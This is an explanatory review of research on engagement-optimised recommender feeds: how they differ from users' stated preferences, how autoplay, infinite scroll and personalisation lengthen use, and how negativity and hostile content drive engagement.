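*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who always pick what is best for them, rather than choosing on impulse, and finds that a company maximising engagement can still serve them badly.

In their model, a system recommends two items at each visit, and the person picks one or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 unit to everybody, on average. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few, so they average zero across everyone. If one person in a hundred loves them, each is worth 99 units to that person.

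The system counts each pick as one success, whether the item was worth 1 unit or 99 to the user. Besbes and colleagues prove that if the niche audience is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement recommends two popular items to everyone forever, so the system never identifies the users who would have loved the other items.

The paper's alternative shows each new person one popular and one niche item, and returns to popular items once the person's choices suggest that they don't care for the niche kind. With the paper's main settings, someone in the majority passes over the niche item on the first visit about 91% of the time. The system then stops offering it, so the test usually takes only one visit for people in the majority.

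The result depends on how much the company cares about later visits. A company that cares only about the current visit loses 10.6% of its engagement, and users gain 29.3% in value. If each visit counts for 99% as much as the one before, the company loses 0.12% and users gain 53.4%.

Most users get none of that gain of about half. Nearly all of it goes to the few people who love niche items, and it is large because, in the model, the fewer of these people there are, the more they enjoy those items. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the system starts with no knowledge of people's tastes, and the conflict persisted when only a small minority strongly liked niche items. The exact percentage seems less reliable than the practical lesson that a system offering several items at once can use one of them to explore and lose little by it.

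There is also evidence that ordinary personalisation helps people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a plain list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. The experiment measured consumer surplus, roughly the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. Economists usually infer this from choices, so the finding relies partly on the disputed assumption that people's choices show what they want. That assumption is safer for purchases than for scrolling through a feed, because buyers have to spend money.

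### The cost of teaching the algorithm

If software learns from behaviour, people could in principle train it by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much of a burden this would be. In the model, System 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, System 1 decides how long the engagement lasts, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will keep the person engaged longest.

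One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. With invented numbers, say the person listens to ten tracks once they start on the singer and five once they start on calm music. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, they have to refuse the singer more than half the time. Each time they refuse, they miss a stretch of music they would have enjoyed somewhat.

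The refusals pay off only for someone who looks far enough ahead. When most other users prefer the tempting content, so that the algorithm offers it by default, the person must care about more than

*b*/(*b* − *a*) rounds of recommendations,

where *b* is what a stretch of the better content is worth to them and *a* is what a stretch of the tempting content is worth. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, they need to look more than five rounds ahead. If the singer is worth 9, they need to look more than ten rounds ahead. Anyone more short-sighted does best, by their own reckoning, to give in, and the algorithm goes on recommending the singer.

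A button for showing disinterest, such as X's "not interested" button, makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. In the first example, if a press lowers the listener's payoff by 1 unit, the required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. The listener can use the button to show disinterest, so they don't have to give up as much of the singer's music.

Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly models their strategies. Both assumptions make it look easier than it is for users to steer the algorithm. Many people also use a feed to avoid having to choose, so they seem unlikely to put effort into training it.

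### What people say about the posts they get

To find out whether engagement and preference diverge, researchers have to ask people about the items a ranking chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for their paper *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the top ten from the person's chronological feed.

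Participants rated all these tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions the author expressed and how it made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also answered questions about hostility and their view of each side. The table shows the differences between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

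| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side afterwards | not asked | −0.17 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose. The exception was politics, where the ranking picked angrier tweets that people wanted less than the newest ones. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a company measuring only time spent would have considered it a clear success.

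Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted out of the same twenty or so. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It also contained less hostility, but almost all of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side, and it included fewer tweets from people on the other side. A feed that readers endorse may therefore do nothing to improve relations between political groups. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

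The third feed could only rearrange about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could draw on far more tweets, including civil posts from the other side, which were rare in this pool. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because people choose whom to follow partly based on what the ranking has shown them.

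Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and respond as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage with reliable sources significantly more.

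This study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded the four volunteers who didn't have one. Their criterion for a gap was also easy to meet. A person had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or less, and an even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

In the interviews that followed, each participant arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented young person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and then compared it with a feed ranked by total engagement. The participants' feeds had less in common with the engagement ranking than random orderings did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. But four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed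 but didn't know which outlets were reliable.

### Whether stated preferences are more reliable

People may say they want careful reporting because it sounds respectable and they give up nothing by saying so in a survey. Morewedge and colleagues have a different reason for rejecting stated preferences as a replacement for behaviour, which is that people often know they prefer something without being able to explain why.

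Milli and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people about particular tweets, mixed together, instead of whether they like divisive content. The results suggest that participants were fairly candid. People trying to look good would probably have rejected attacks on their political opponents, but such attacks remained about as common in the feeds built from participants' answers.

Kim and colleagues used the coins to make participants choose rather than claim to want everything worthy at once. They also avoided labels such as "divisive" and had participants design feeds for invented people so that they wouldn't feel judged on their own habits. But what people think a stranger should read is not necessarily what they want to read themselves. This difference may explain why these participants kept a mix of political views, whereas the feeds built from Twitter users' answers about their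 own reading showed less from the other side.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) also asked people how they felt after reading a recommended article. First, 898 people rated articles by how much they actually wanted to read them and how much they ideally would want to. The researchers trained one model on each set of ratings, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models' recommendations differed. In a typical case, the "ideal" model recommended personal finance tips and the "actual" model recommended a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

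| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so the later ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. Both kinds of recommendation did better than a random article on every measure. People offered their ideal article said they would pay about a fifth more for the service, though nobody had to pay.

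Some participants may still have answered to seem respectable, since few people like to admit that reading about a paternity scandal was a good use of their time. But they also said they enjoyed the worthier article less, which someone eager to impress would have had reason to hide. That makes it harder to dismiss the whole result on those grounds. Participants appear to want both enjoyment and benefit, and clicks measure enjoyment better than benefit.

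How researchers ask people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, 29% preferred the baseline feed and the rest had no preference. Another group used structured manual controls instead, and their preferences split almost evenly. Stated preferences may therefore seem unreliable partly because people have to express them in a form that doesn't suit them.

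Companies could also train their algorithms on more deliberate behaviour. Morewedge and colleagues describe an audit of two Facebook algorithms, one trained on what people looked at in their news feed and the other on whom they added as friends, a choice that usually takes more thought. The news feed algorithm showed more bias against people outside the user's own group.

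## How convenience lengthens use

Netflix starts the next episode automatically, so viewers can keep watching without having to think about it. Features like this save people effort, and many also remove a point at which people used to stop. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these features fairly well, but have hardly measured the effects of others.

### Personalised selection in place of search

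Netflix offers Americans about 7,000 films and series, far too many for anyone to look through in an evening. Personalised selection spares viewers most of the searching and makes them less likely to find nothing they want to watch and do something else. Netflix shows people rows of titles to choose from, whereas TikTok starts playing a video as soon as they open the app.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million American Netflix users to estimate how much engagement the recommendations add. In the model, engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix used the kind of algorithm it had ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

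Most of the gain comes from good matching. The researchers compared how likely a person who gets a recommendation for a title is to watch it with how likely an average person is to watch it without one. About 51% of the difference was because the first person was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% was because the recommendation had a larger effect on the people Netflix chose for it, and only 7% came from the effect it would have on anyone. Moderately popular titles benefited most. Viewing was also spread over a wider range of titles than it would be with a list of hits.

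So personalisation helps people find things that suit them, but how much this is worth to them is less clear. The researchers, all of whom have worked for Netflix, decline to give a precise value. Their model combines saved effort and better information into one "bonus" for recommended titles, so it gives no separate figure for the searching people avoid.

Personalisation probably has a larger effect on TikTok than on Netflix. In their calculations, the researchers kept Netflix's "continue watching" row unchanged, so someone halfway through a series could keep watching it regardless of what else Netflix recommended.

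### Autoplay

Netflix's autoplay starts the next episode five seconds after one ends unless the viewer stops it. This saves viewers from reaching for the remote, but it also means they have to act quickly if they want to stop at the end of an episode, an obvious time to go to bed.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested this with 76 regular viewers in the United States. Half of them turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, and the researchers compared everyone's viewing with what they had watched over the previous six months. Before the study, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes.

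Turning autoplay off reduced daily viewing by 21 minutes relative to the other group and shortened sessions by almost 18 minutes. The change added only 24 seconds to the average gap between episodes, so the time needed to press a button can't explain the difference. People seem to have used the gap to decide whether to continue. One participant said that having to start each episode made them notice they were on their third. The time between sessions did not change significantly, which suggests that autoplay keeps people watching longer but doesn't bring them back sooner.

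The 21 minutes is a rough figure from a small, short study. Both groups watched more per day than before, perhaps because they were thinking about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased less. Netflix's logs also don't show whether anyone is watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and autoplay keeps playing episodes after they fall asleep. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore be episodes that played while nobody was watching.

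Brennan Schaffner, the study's lead author, told UChicago News, in *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, that five seconds is "hardly enough time" for viewers to revisit what they came for. Many viewers still like autoplay. About half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, including one who did not want to leave a "comfortable bed" to find the remote. About a third planned to keep it off, and the rest were undecided. Autoplay may therefore exploit some viewers and help others.

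### Endless scrolling and very short videos

Infinite scroll loads more posts as a person nears the bottom of the page. They don't have to click through to the next page, and they never reach the end.

*Design Frictions on Social Media* (Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer, 2024) compared ordinary scrolling with a feed that made people react to each post, or press "not interested", before they could see the next. Thirty students browsed the same 30 posts, half with each version. Those who had to react recognised the posts much better in a later test, but they also took longer to browse them (8.7 minutes, compared with 3.3), which may explain the difference. More than half of the 15 who had to react found it frustrating, and only three wanted more apps to work this way.

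Both feeds stopped after 30 posts, so the experiment tested the effort of moving on but not the effect of an endless feed. Ruiz and colleagues describe earlier work that came closer to testing this. Researchers divided Twitter into lists and told people when they had run out of new posts, and people felt more in control of their scrolling. This is evidence about how endless feeds feel to use, but it doesn't establish how much time they add.

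A feed can also make each commitment smaller. In *Just One More Clip* (2026), Bao models a viewer who feels a temporary pull towards whatever is immediately ahead. Let *x* be the real value of a minute of video, after subtracting what else the person could do with it. Let *κ* be the extra appeal that temptation gives to each minute, and *χ* the number of minutes that feel tempting. A video lasting *n* minutes then appears to be worth

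*nx* + *κ* × (the smaller of *n* and *χ*).

Suppose each minute of video is really worth −1 to a viewer, but temptation makes each of the next two minutes seem worth 3 more. A one-minute clip seems to be worth −1 + 3 = 2, so the viewer watches it. They expect to stop after two clips, but by then the next two minutes have become tempting, so they continue. After half an hour, they have lost 30 units. A ten-minute video would have seemed to be worth −10 + 6 = −4, so they would not have started it. In this example, the viewer would avoid the loss if every video were longer than six minutes.

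Bao tests the idea with data from an American app for short dramas, which people watch in episodes of about a minute. Across 353 series, each extra minute of episode length was associated with a completion rate about 2.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 11.4%. This is weak evidence by itself because, among series with the same number of episodes, those with longer episodes take longer to watch, so fewer people would finish them anyway.

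Purchases on the app are more revealing. Viewers of its biggest hit could pay $4.99 for about eight episodes or buy a larger pack at a much lower price per episode. Some people bought small packs repeatedly and ended up paying more, perhaps because they kept expecting to stop soon, or because they were unsure whether they would like the show. Bao calculated that replacing everyone's first small pack with the $9.99 one would have saved money on average only for people who bought that first pack between episodes 40 and 70. For people who bought earlier in the series, starting with a small pack was sensible.

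### Notifications and default settings

Notifications save people the trouble of remembering to check an app. They affect the time between visits, which autoplay left much the same, by giving people who have closed the app a reason to reopen it. Facebook's year-long test of sending fewer notifications suggests that notifications can work at first and then backfire.

When a feature is on by default, people don't have to decide whether to have it. Netflix turns autoplay on for everyone. Since 2020 it has let people turn autoplay off, but only through a web browser, and most participants in the experiment usually watched on a television. Before the experiment, all of the participants had autoplay on, though 62% disagreed that they liked the next item to play automatically. When the study ended, one person planned to turn it back on because "I like putting things back like they were". Leaving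 a default setting unchanged is therefore weak evidence that someone likes it.

TikTok users may need to press "Not Interested" repeatedly to keep a topic out of their feeds, according to research reported by Northeastern Global News (2026).

### Feeds without personalisation

Personalisation is the main convenience of a feed, and researchers can test its effect by asking people to turn it off. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and felt better able to regulate their use, but they enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so some of the change could have come from a week of answering daily surveys about their TikTok use.

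Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, ran a two-week experiment with 612 people in the European Union. A comparison group used TikTok as normal, according to the researchers' abstract for SIPS (2025), a psychology conference. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control, but had no measurable effect on mental health or political polarisation. Participants also felt that the algorithm responded less to their preferences.

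Cutting a feed down reduces time spent more than making it less personal does. Holzer, of the University of Neuchâtel, reports a field experiment with 138 Facebook users in which reducing the news feed to a minimum cut time on the site by 64%. When people could manage what their reduced feed contained, time on the site fell by 39%.

A drop in use alone doesn't show that personalisation was exploiting anyone. The improvement in self-regulation is better evidence, because it suggests that people had struggled to control some of the time they no longer spent. The loss of enjoyment suggests that they had also valued some of that time.

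A Chinese experiment also followed people after the change ended. Researchers asked some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to do without personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app completely. They ran one version in the spring and summer of 2022, registered as *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), and another from December 2024. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), the plan for the later version, had people log out and watch as guests, while a program checked eight times a day whether they had logged back in.

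*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports that people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin significantly less after the four weeks ended. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and had a more negative view of the app. Their cognitive ability did not change, so the reported improvement may have come from having more time, or from feeling good about using it differently. The summary of results does not specify which version it covers.

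The people who had stopped completely did not change their later use, and their mental health was worse. If Douyin were simply a habit that weakens without practice, their use should have fallen the most. Perhaps people who kept watching an impersonal feed saw how dull much of Douyin was, while those who stayed away just missed it. Or weeks of logged-out viewing may have left the algorithm with out-of-date information, making the feed less appealing when people returned to it. Gao and colleagues planned to ask participants whether the recommendations had become worse.

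### How ease becomes habit

The best estimate of how much people overuse social media comes from an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes the experiment and two problems that can reinforce each other. Habit formation means that using something now makes a person use it more later. A self-control problem means that a person plans to use something less but gives in when the time comes. Someone who gives in today strengthens the habit, so they will want to use the app more tomorrow.

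In one study, an app on participants' Android phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants for three weeks, at $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes less a day than the comparison group, about a fifth of the original reduction.

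To measure self-control, the researchers let another group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, and the whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which someone with no self-control problem would have no reason to do.

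Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. That is about twice the reduction the limits achieved, so the estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment. One reason for the gap may be that participants set their limits too loosely, since they consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones.

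The effect also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of people said they did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% said they wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

The researchers estimate that the overuse costs each person only $4.62 over three weeks, which at 48 minutes a day is less than 30 cents for each excess hour. People evidently get something out of the time they would rather not have spent, although that time has no value in the System 1 and System 2 model. Allcott and colleagues also stress that people can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it.

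The experiment's figures could be too low for today's feeds, because it did not track the TikTok app and short videos have spread to most other platforms since 2020. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population also raised the estimate. On the other hand, participants volunteered through Facebook adverts, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that matched their own goals. Most people get no such guidance, and few use the limits already on their phones.

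### Putting friction back

A strict limit can lock people out of an app when they have a good reason to use it, but they can ignore a limit that is easy to override. A delay may avoid both problems. In the 2020 experiment, some people could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a person who has to wait two minutes will decide more calmly, but can still open the app to find an address. Allcott and colleagues are still analysing which version worked best.

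Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen add a short pause before another app opens. Ruiz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such pauses, whose length people could adjust, increased intentional use over time. The built-in limits on Apple and Google phones usually let people continue immediately.

In Bao's model of the short-drama app, a compulsory five-minute break before buying more episodes would make the average user 18 cents better off. A default time limit would make them 31 cents better off if they would pay 50 cents to avoid the trouble of turning it off. Both figures are calculated from the model rather than measured in a trial, and they assume that viewers don't foresee their own temptation.

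### Whether to call it addiction

Allcott and colleagues define "addiction" as habit combined with poor self-control, and by that definition many of their participants were at least mildly addicted. Psychiatrists are more cautious. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not include social media addiction.

Surveys usually adapt questions about other addictions, such as whether people have tried and failed to cut down. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) classed 27% of 1,590 TikTok users as "highly likely addicted" on this basis. In the 2020 experiment, 41% of people often or always experienced at least one sign of severe addiction, and 84% at least one moderate sign, which could be as ordinary as checking the phone on waking. The share of people classed as addicted seems to depend heavily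 on the threshold researchers use.

Time on the app is a poor substitute for these questions. The TikTok researchers obtained usage records from 107 of their participants and trained software to identify those highly likely to be addicted. This group spent more time watching and returned throughout the day, but *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* concluded that they were difficult to identify from usage alone.

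In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (2026), Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues looked for three patterns found in drug addiction, without scanning anyone's brain. Participants repeatedly chose whether to earn time on an app by making an effort that was adjusted to their ability. The researchers estimated each person's general willingness to accept these offers, which they called "wanting", and measured "liking" by asking people how much they enjoyed the app.

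One experiment compared TikTok with Netflix among 95 young adults. The other compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they didn't. It also tested TikTok with the colour and sound removed.

| Sign of addiction | What an addiction theory predicts | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Strong wanting | More wanting for TikTok than for Netflix, and more among people who feel addicted | No clear difference in either comparison |
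| Wanting that outstrips liking | A wider gap for TikTok because people want it more | A wider gap for TikTok, but because people liked it less |
| Persistence when the reward gets worse | People who feel addicted keep working for spoiled TikTok | No sign of this, and a slight tendency in the opposite direction |

None of the three patterns was related to scores on the most widely used questionnaire for social media addiction. People who felt addicted also liked normal TikTok more than other participants did, whereas the pleasure of a drug tends to stay the same or fade as craving grows. Gunschera and colleagues conclude that treatments borrowed from drug addiction, including complete abstinence, may not suit these people. The Douyin experiment gives this some support, since four weeks of abstinence left later use unchanged.

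These negative results are weaker evidence than they appear. Netflix also has autoplay and personalised recommendations, so people may want both apps equally because both are unusually hard to resist. The comparison of wanting between people who did and didn't feel addicted was almost uninformative, because the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

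Making TikTok worse caused people to like it far less but didn't change how much they wanted it, whether or not they felt addicted. Either everyone keeps wanting TikTok when it gets worse, which is close to what the researchers were looking for, or their measure of wanting doesn't detect changes in a reward's value.

The two research groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Allcott and colleagues measured people's behaviour over weeks, while Gunschera and colleagues looked for a particular mechanism behind it. People can have a harmful self-control problem without the mechanism of drug addiction, as they can with unhealthy food. For most users, "self-control problem" fits the evidence better than "addiction" and is a weaker claim.

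### Whether feeds create a taste for ease

Convenience features might strengthen people's preference for ease as well as serve it, so that people who are used to a feed become less willing to search, wait or choose. Researchers would need to show that people want ease more after using the feed than before, preferably in other parts of life, and not just that their sessions got longer.

Much of the evidence shows only longer sessions. Turning autoplay off shortened viewing within days, which shows the feature's effect but not a lasting change in the viewer. Figures showing that people's use grows don't establish a lasting change either. YPulse's *Once TikTok’s algorithm learns users’ vibe* (2025) describes a Washington Post analysis of more than 1,000 TikTok users, whose average daily watch time roughly doubled over six months. According to ConnectSafely's *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, light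 users went from opening the app four times a day to eight over five months, and from swiping every 15.1 seconds to every 12.9. They might have swiped faster because they had become less patient with each video, or because they had become quicker at recognising what they liked. There was also no comparison group.

After the payments in the 2020 experiment, people still used social media less six weeks later. This lasting change was in their habit of using particular apps, which can weaken without any change in a general preference for convenience. Someone can lose the habit of opening Instagram and still like ready meals just as much. The lasting fall in Douyin use is likewise evidence only of a change in the habit of using one app.

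Only one of these experiments measured a broader preference: patience, or how willing people are to wait for a larger reward. Gong, Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, asked Chinese students to turn off recommendations in their short-video apps, either for a single laboratory session or for four weeks. Turning recommendations off increased patience only in men.

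In *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience*, Li suggests that feeds could make people less used to waiting by removing the search for videos, but could also make them more patient by improving their mood with a steady supply of enjoyable ones. The researchers attribute the difference in patience between men and women to men's preference for highly stimulating videos. If that is right, the content made men less patient, and the ease of getting it may have mattered little.

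The result also needs to be replicated. The researchers registered the study in May 2025, two years after it ended, so readers cannot check which comparisons they had planned in advance. Patience about money is related to the wish for convenience, but different from it. Someone might wait a month for a larger payment and still hate looking for something to watch.

Other fast technology may have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* describes experiments by Yuanyuan Li and colleagues in which dealing with a fast AI agent made people favour sooner rewards. The researchers think this happens because speed makes any later wait feel longer. The effect could be a brief reaction to the task people had just done, and the experiments did not involve feeds.

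The experiments support the claim that convenience makes people use an app for longer and that using it can become a habit. They have not shown that convenience makes people want more convenience in general. The effect on men's patience is the only result here that comes close, and some evidence counts against the idea. After less than three weeks without Netflix's autoplay, about a third of the people who had turned it off wanted to keep it off, although they had had at least six months to get used to autoplay. Their liking for ease did not stop them from coming to prefer a little effort.

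## How feeds respond to the wish for safety

A person who wants to feel safe has reason to watch for danger and to stay with what they know. Both habits can increase engagement with feeds, but researchers have collected far more data on danger and hostility than on familiarity. A later section covers the related wish for company without the risk of rejection, which matters most for chatbots.

### Why threats hold attention

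People notice bad news quickly. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) summarises evidence that this bias begins in infancy and works automatically in adults. One explanation is that people who know about a possible harm can plan for it or avoid it. Other people's anger and fear also attract attention, since they may warn of something the observer hasn't seen.

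People also watch for others who break moral rules. In the Scientific American article *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, William Brady, a social psychologist at Northwestern University, argues that this helps groups cooperate because they can punish the rule-breakers.

Ranking software can pick up these habits without having a category for danger. *Where do Nextdoor communities exist and what do they talk about*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes a study of posts on Nextdoor, an app where neighbours post to each other. Only about 6% of the posts were about suspicious people. Posts requesting or offering services were the most common, but posts about suspicious people or activities got the most comments on average.

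Suppose a feed used X's published weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. If a post about a lost cat has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If a post about a stranger trying car doors has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, it scores 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 and ranks first. Viewing time would add to its lead if people replayed the video to check whether the street was theirs. (The probabilities are invented, and Nextdoor may use quite different weights.)

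Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how humans learn from their peers* (2023) summarises a review article in which Brady and colleagues set out the wider problem. They say that people readily learn from prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information, which they call PRIME. In a village, copying the most successful farmer is sensible, and a furious accusation probably concerns somebody the listener has to deal with. A feed can gather furious accusations from millions of strangers. The number a person sees depends on what gets a response, so it is a poor guide to how often people misbehave. Prestige is also less informative online, because people can fake it.

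Brady calls this mismatch "functional misalignment". Learning from others helps people cooperate and solve problems, whereas engagement ranking selects whatever keeps them on the platform. The Twitter audit described earlier supports part of the argument, since the engagement ranking did favour angrier tweets. There is less evidence that people come away with a false picture of society, and Brady says research on this is in its infancy. The evolutionary story is even harder to test, but the argument doesn't depend on it as long as people today learn about the world from their feeds.

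### Clicks on bad news

The best evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, an American site known for clickbait, which tested different headlines for the same story on randomly chosen readers. Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. On average, 1.39% of people who saw a headline clicked on it. The effect on any one reader is tiny, but a publisher could raise clicks per million views from 13,900 to about 14,220 just by adding one negative word.

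A taste for bad news fits these results better than alertness to threat does. Robertson and colleagues expected words expressing fear to increase clicks, but these words reduced them, as did moral words. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The method also counts some words unrelated to danger as negative. For example, one of the most popular headlines in a test about cannabis counted as negative because it ended with a swear word.

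The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and reading is private. If so, a feed that rewards replies and reposts will favour alarm and outrage more than one that rewards clicks. The test also took place on Upworthy, which presented itself as a source of positive news, so negative words may have stood out more there than they would elsewhere.

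### Crime posts and fear of crime

Seeing a lot of crime on an app may lead people to overestimate how common it is. Adam Fetterman, a psychologist at the University of Houston, surveyed 400 Americans and found that users of neighbourhood apps perceived more local crime than non-users, even after he accounted for actual crime rates. In *Study Finds Neighborhood Apps Increase Perceptions of Crime Rates*, Fickman reports Fetterman's explanation that people rely on examples they can easily remember and that the apps keep supplying new ones.

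Hopp, Ferrucci and Reeves (2026) polled 1,806 adults in 2023 for *Nextdoor use and support for aggressive policing* and found that frequent Nextdoor users were more concerned about crime than other people. Axios' *Nextdoor fuels crime fears in neighborhoods, study finds* (2026) reports that this concern was associated with more support for tactics such as stop-and-frisk and for giving the police military-grade weapons. Nextdoor told Axios that it agrees crime posts need context and that it designs the product to reduce sensational ones.

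Despite the headlines, neither survey can establish that the apps cause the fear, because people who already worry about crime have more reason to join. According to CU Boulder's *Nextdoor labor* (2026), the researchers expected users who distrusted their neighbours to worry most, but trusting users worried more. This fits the idea that the posts have an effect, since a report of a prowler is more alarming to someone who believes it. But trusting people may differ from others in many ways, and only an experiment that hid crime posts from some users could establish whether the posts cause fear.

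Some fear of crime is useful. *Tuning into the World* (Chordia, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes functional fear, which leads people to take precautions that make them feel safer without making their lives worse, from dysfunctional fear, which makes their lives worse without making them feel safer. It cites a London survey in which 27% of people had dysfunctional fear and 8% had functional fear. An alert serves someone's wish for safety if it gets them to lock the shed, but exploits that wish if it keeps them checking the app at midnight, feeling no safer and wishing they could stop.

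Chordia and colleagues interviewed 16 people in one Atlanta neighbourhood about features of safety apps, then surveyed a national group to check their findings. They suspected, for example, that endless scrolling makes crime seem endless, and that a map of neighbours offering help might reassure people. But they chose only people who already had a dysfunctional fear of crime, and recruited them while shootings in Atlanta were rising, so their work is more useful for designing a less frightening app than for estimating how much fear existing apps cause.

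### What people do when hostile posts disappear

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a more rigorous test of whether platforms lose engagement if they hide hostile content. The researchers recruited 742 people in the summer of 2022, mostly through Twitter adverts, and had them install a browser extension. The extension recorded their activity for two weeks, and for the next six weeks it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them.

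"Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The software estimated what share of people would call each item toxic and hid anything above 30%. This removed 7% of the posts and comments and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

| Measure | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 1.3 minutes a day less (9%) |
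| Adverts seen on Facebook | 2.3 a day fewer (27%) |
| Adverts seen on Twitter | 0.5 a day fewer (6%) |
| Time on 38 related sites without the filter | 1.8 minutes a day more (22%) |
| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Facebook | 30% lower |
| Toxicity of what participants wrote on Twitter | 25% lower |

Without hostile content, a combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. So hostility holds people's attention, but most of their use continued without it. The extra time they spent elsewhere went mainly to other social media, such as Reddit. If only one company removes hostile content, it may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors, and those users may not spend much more time offline.

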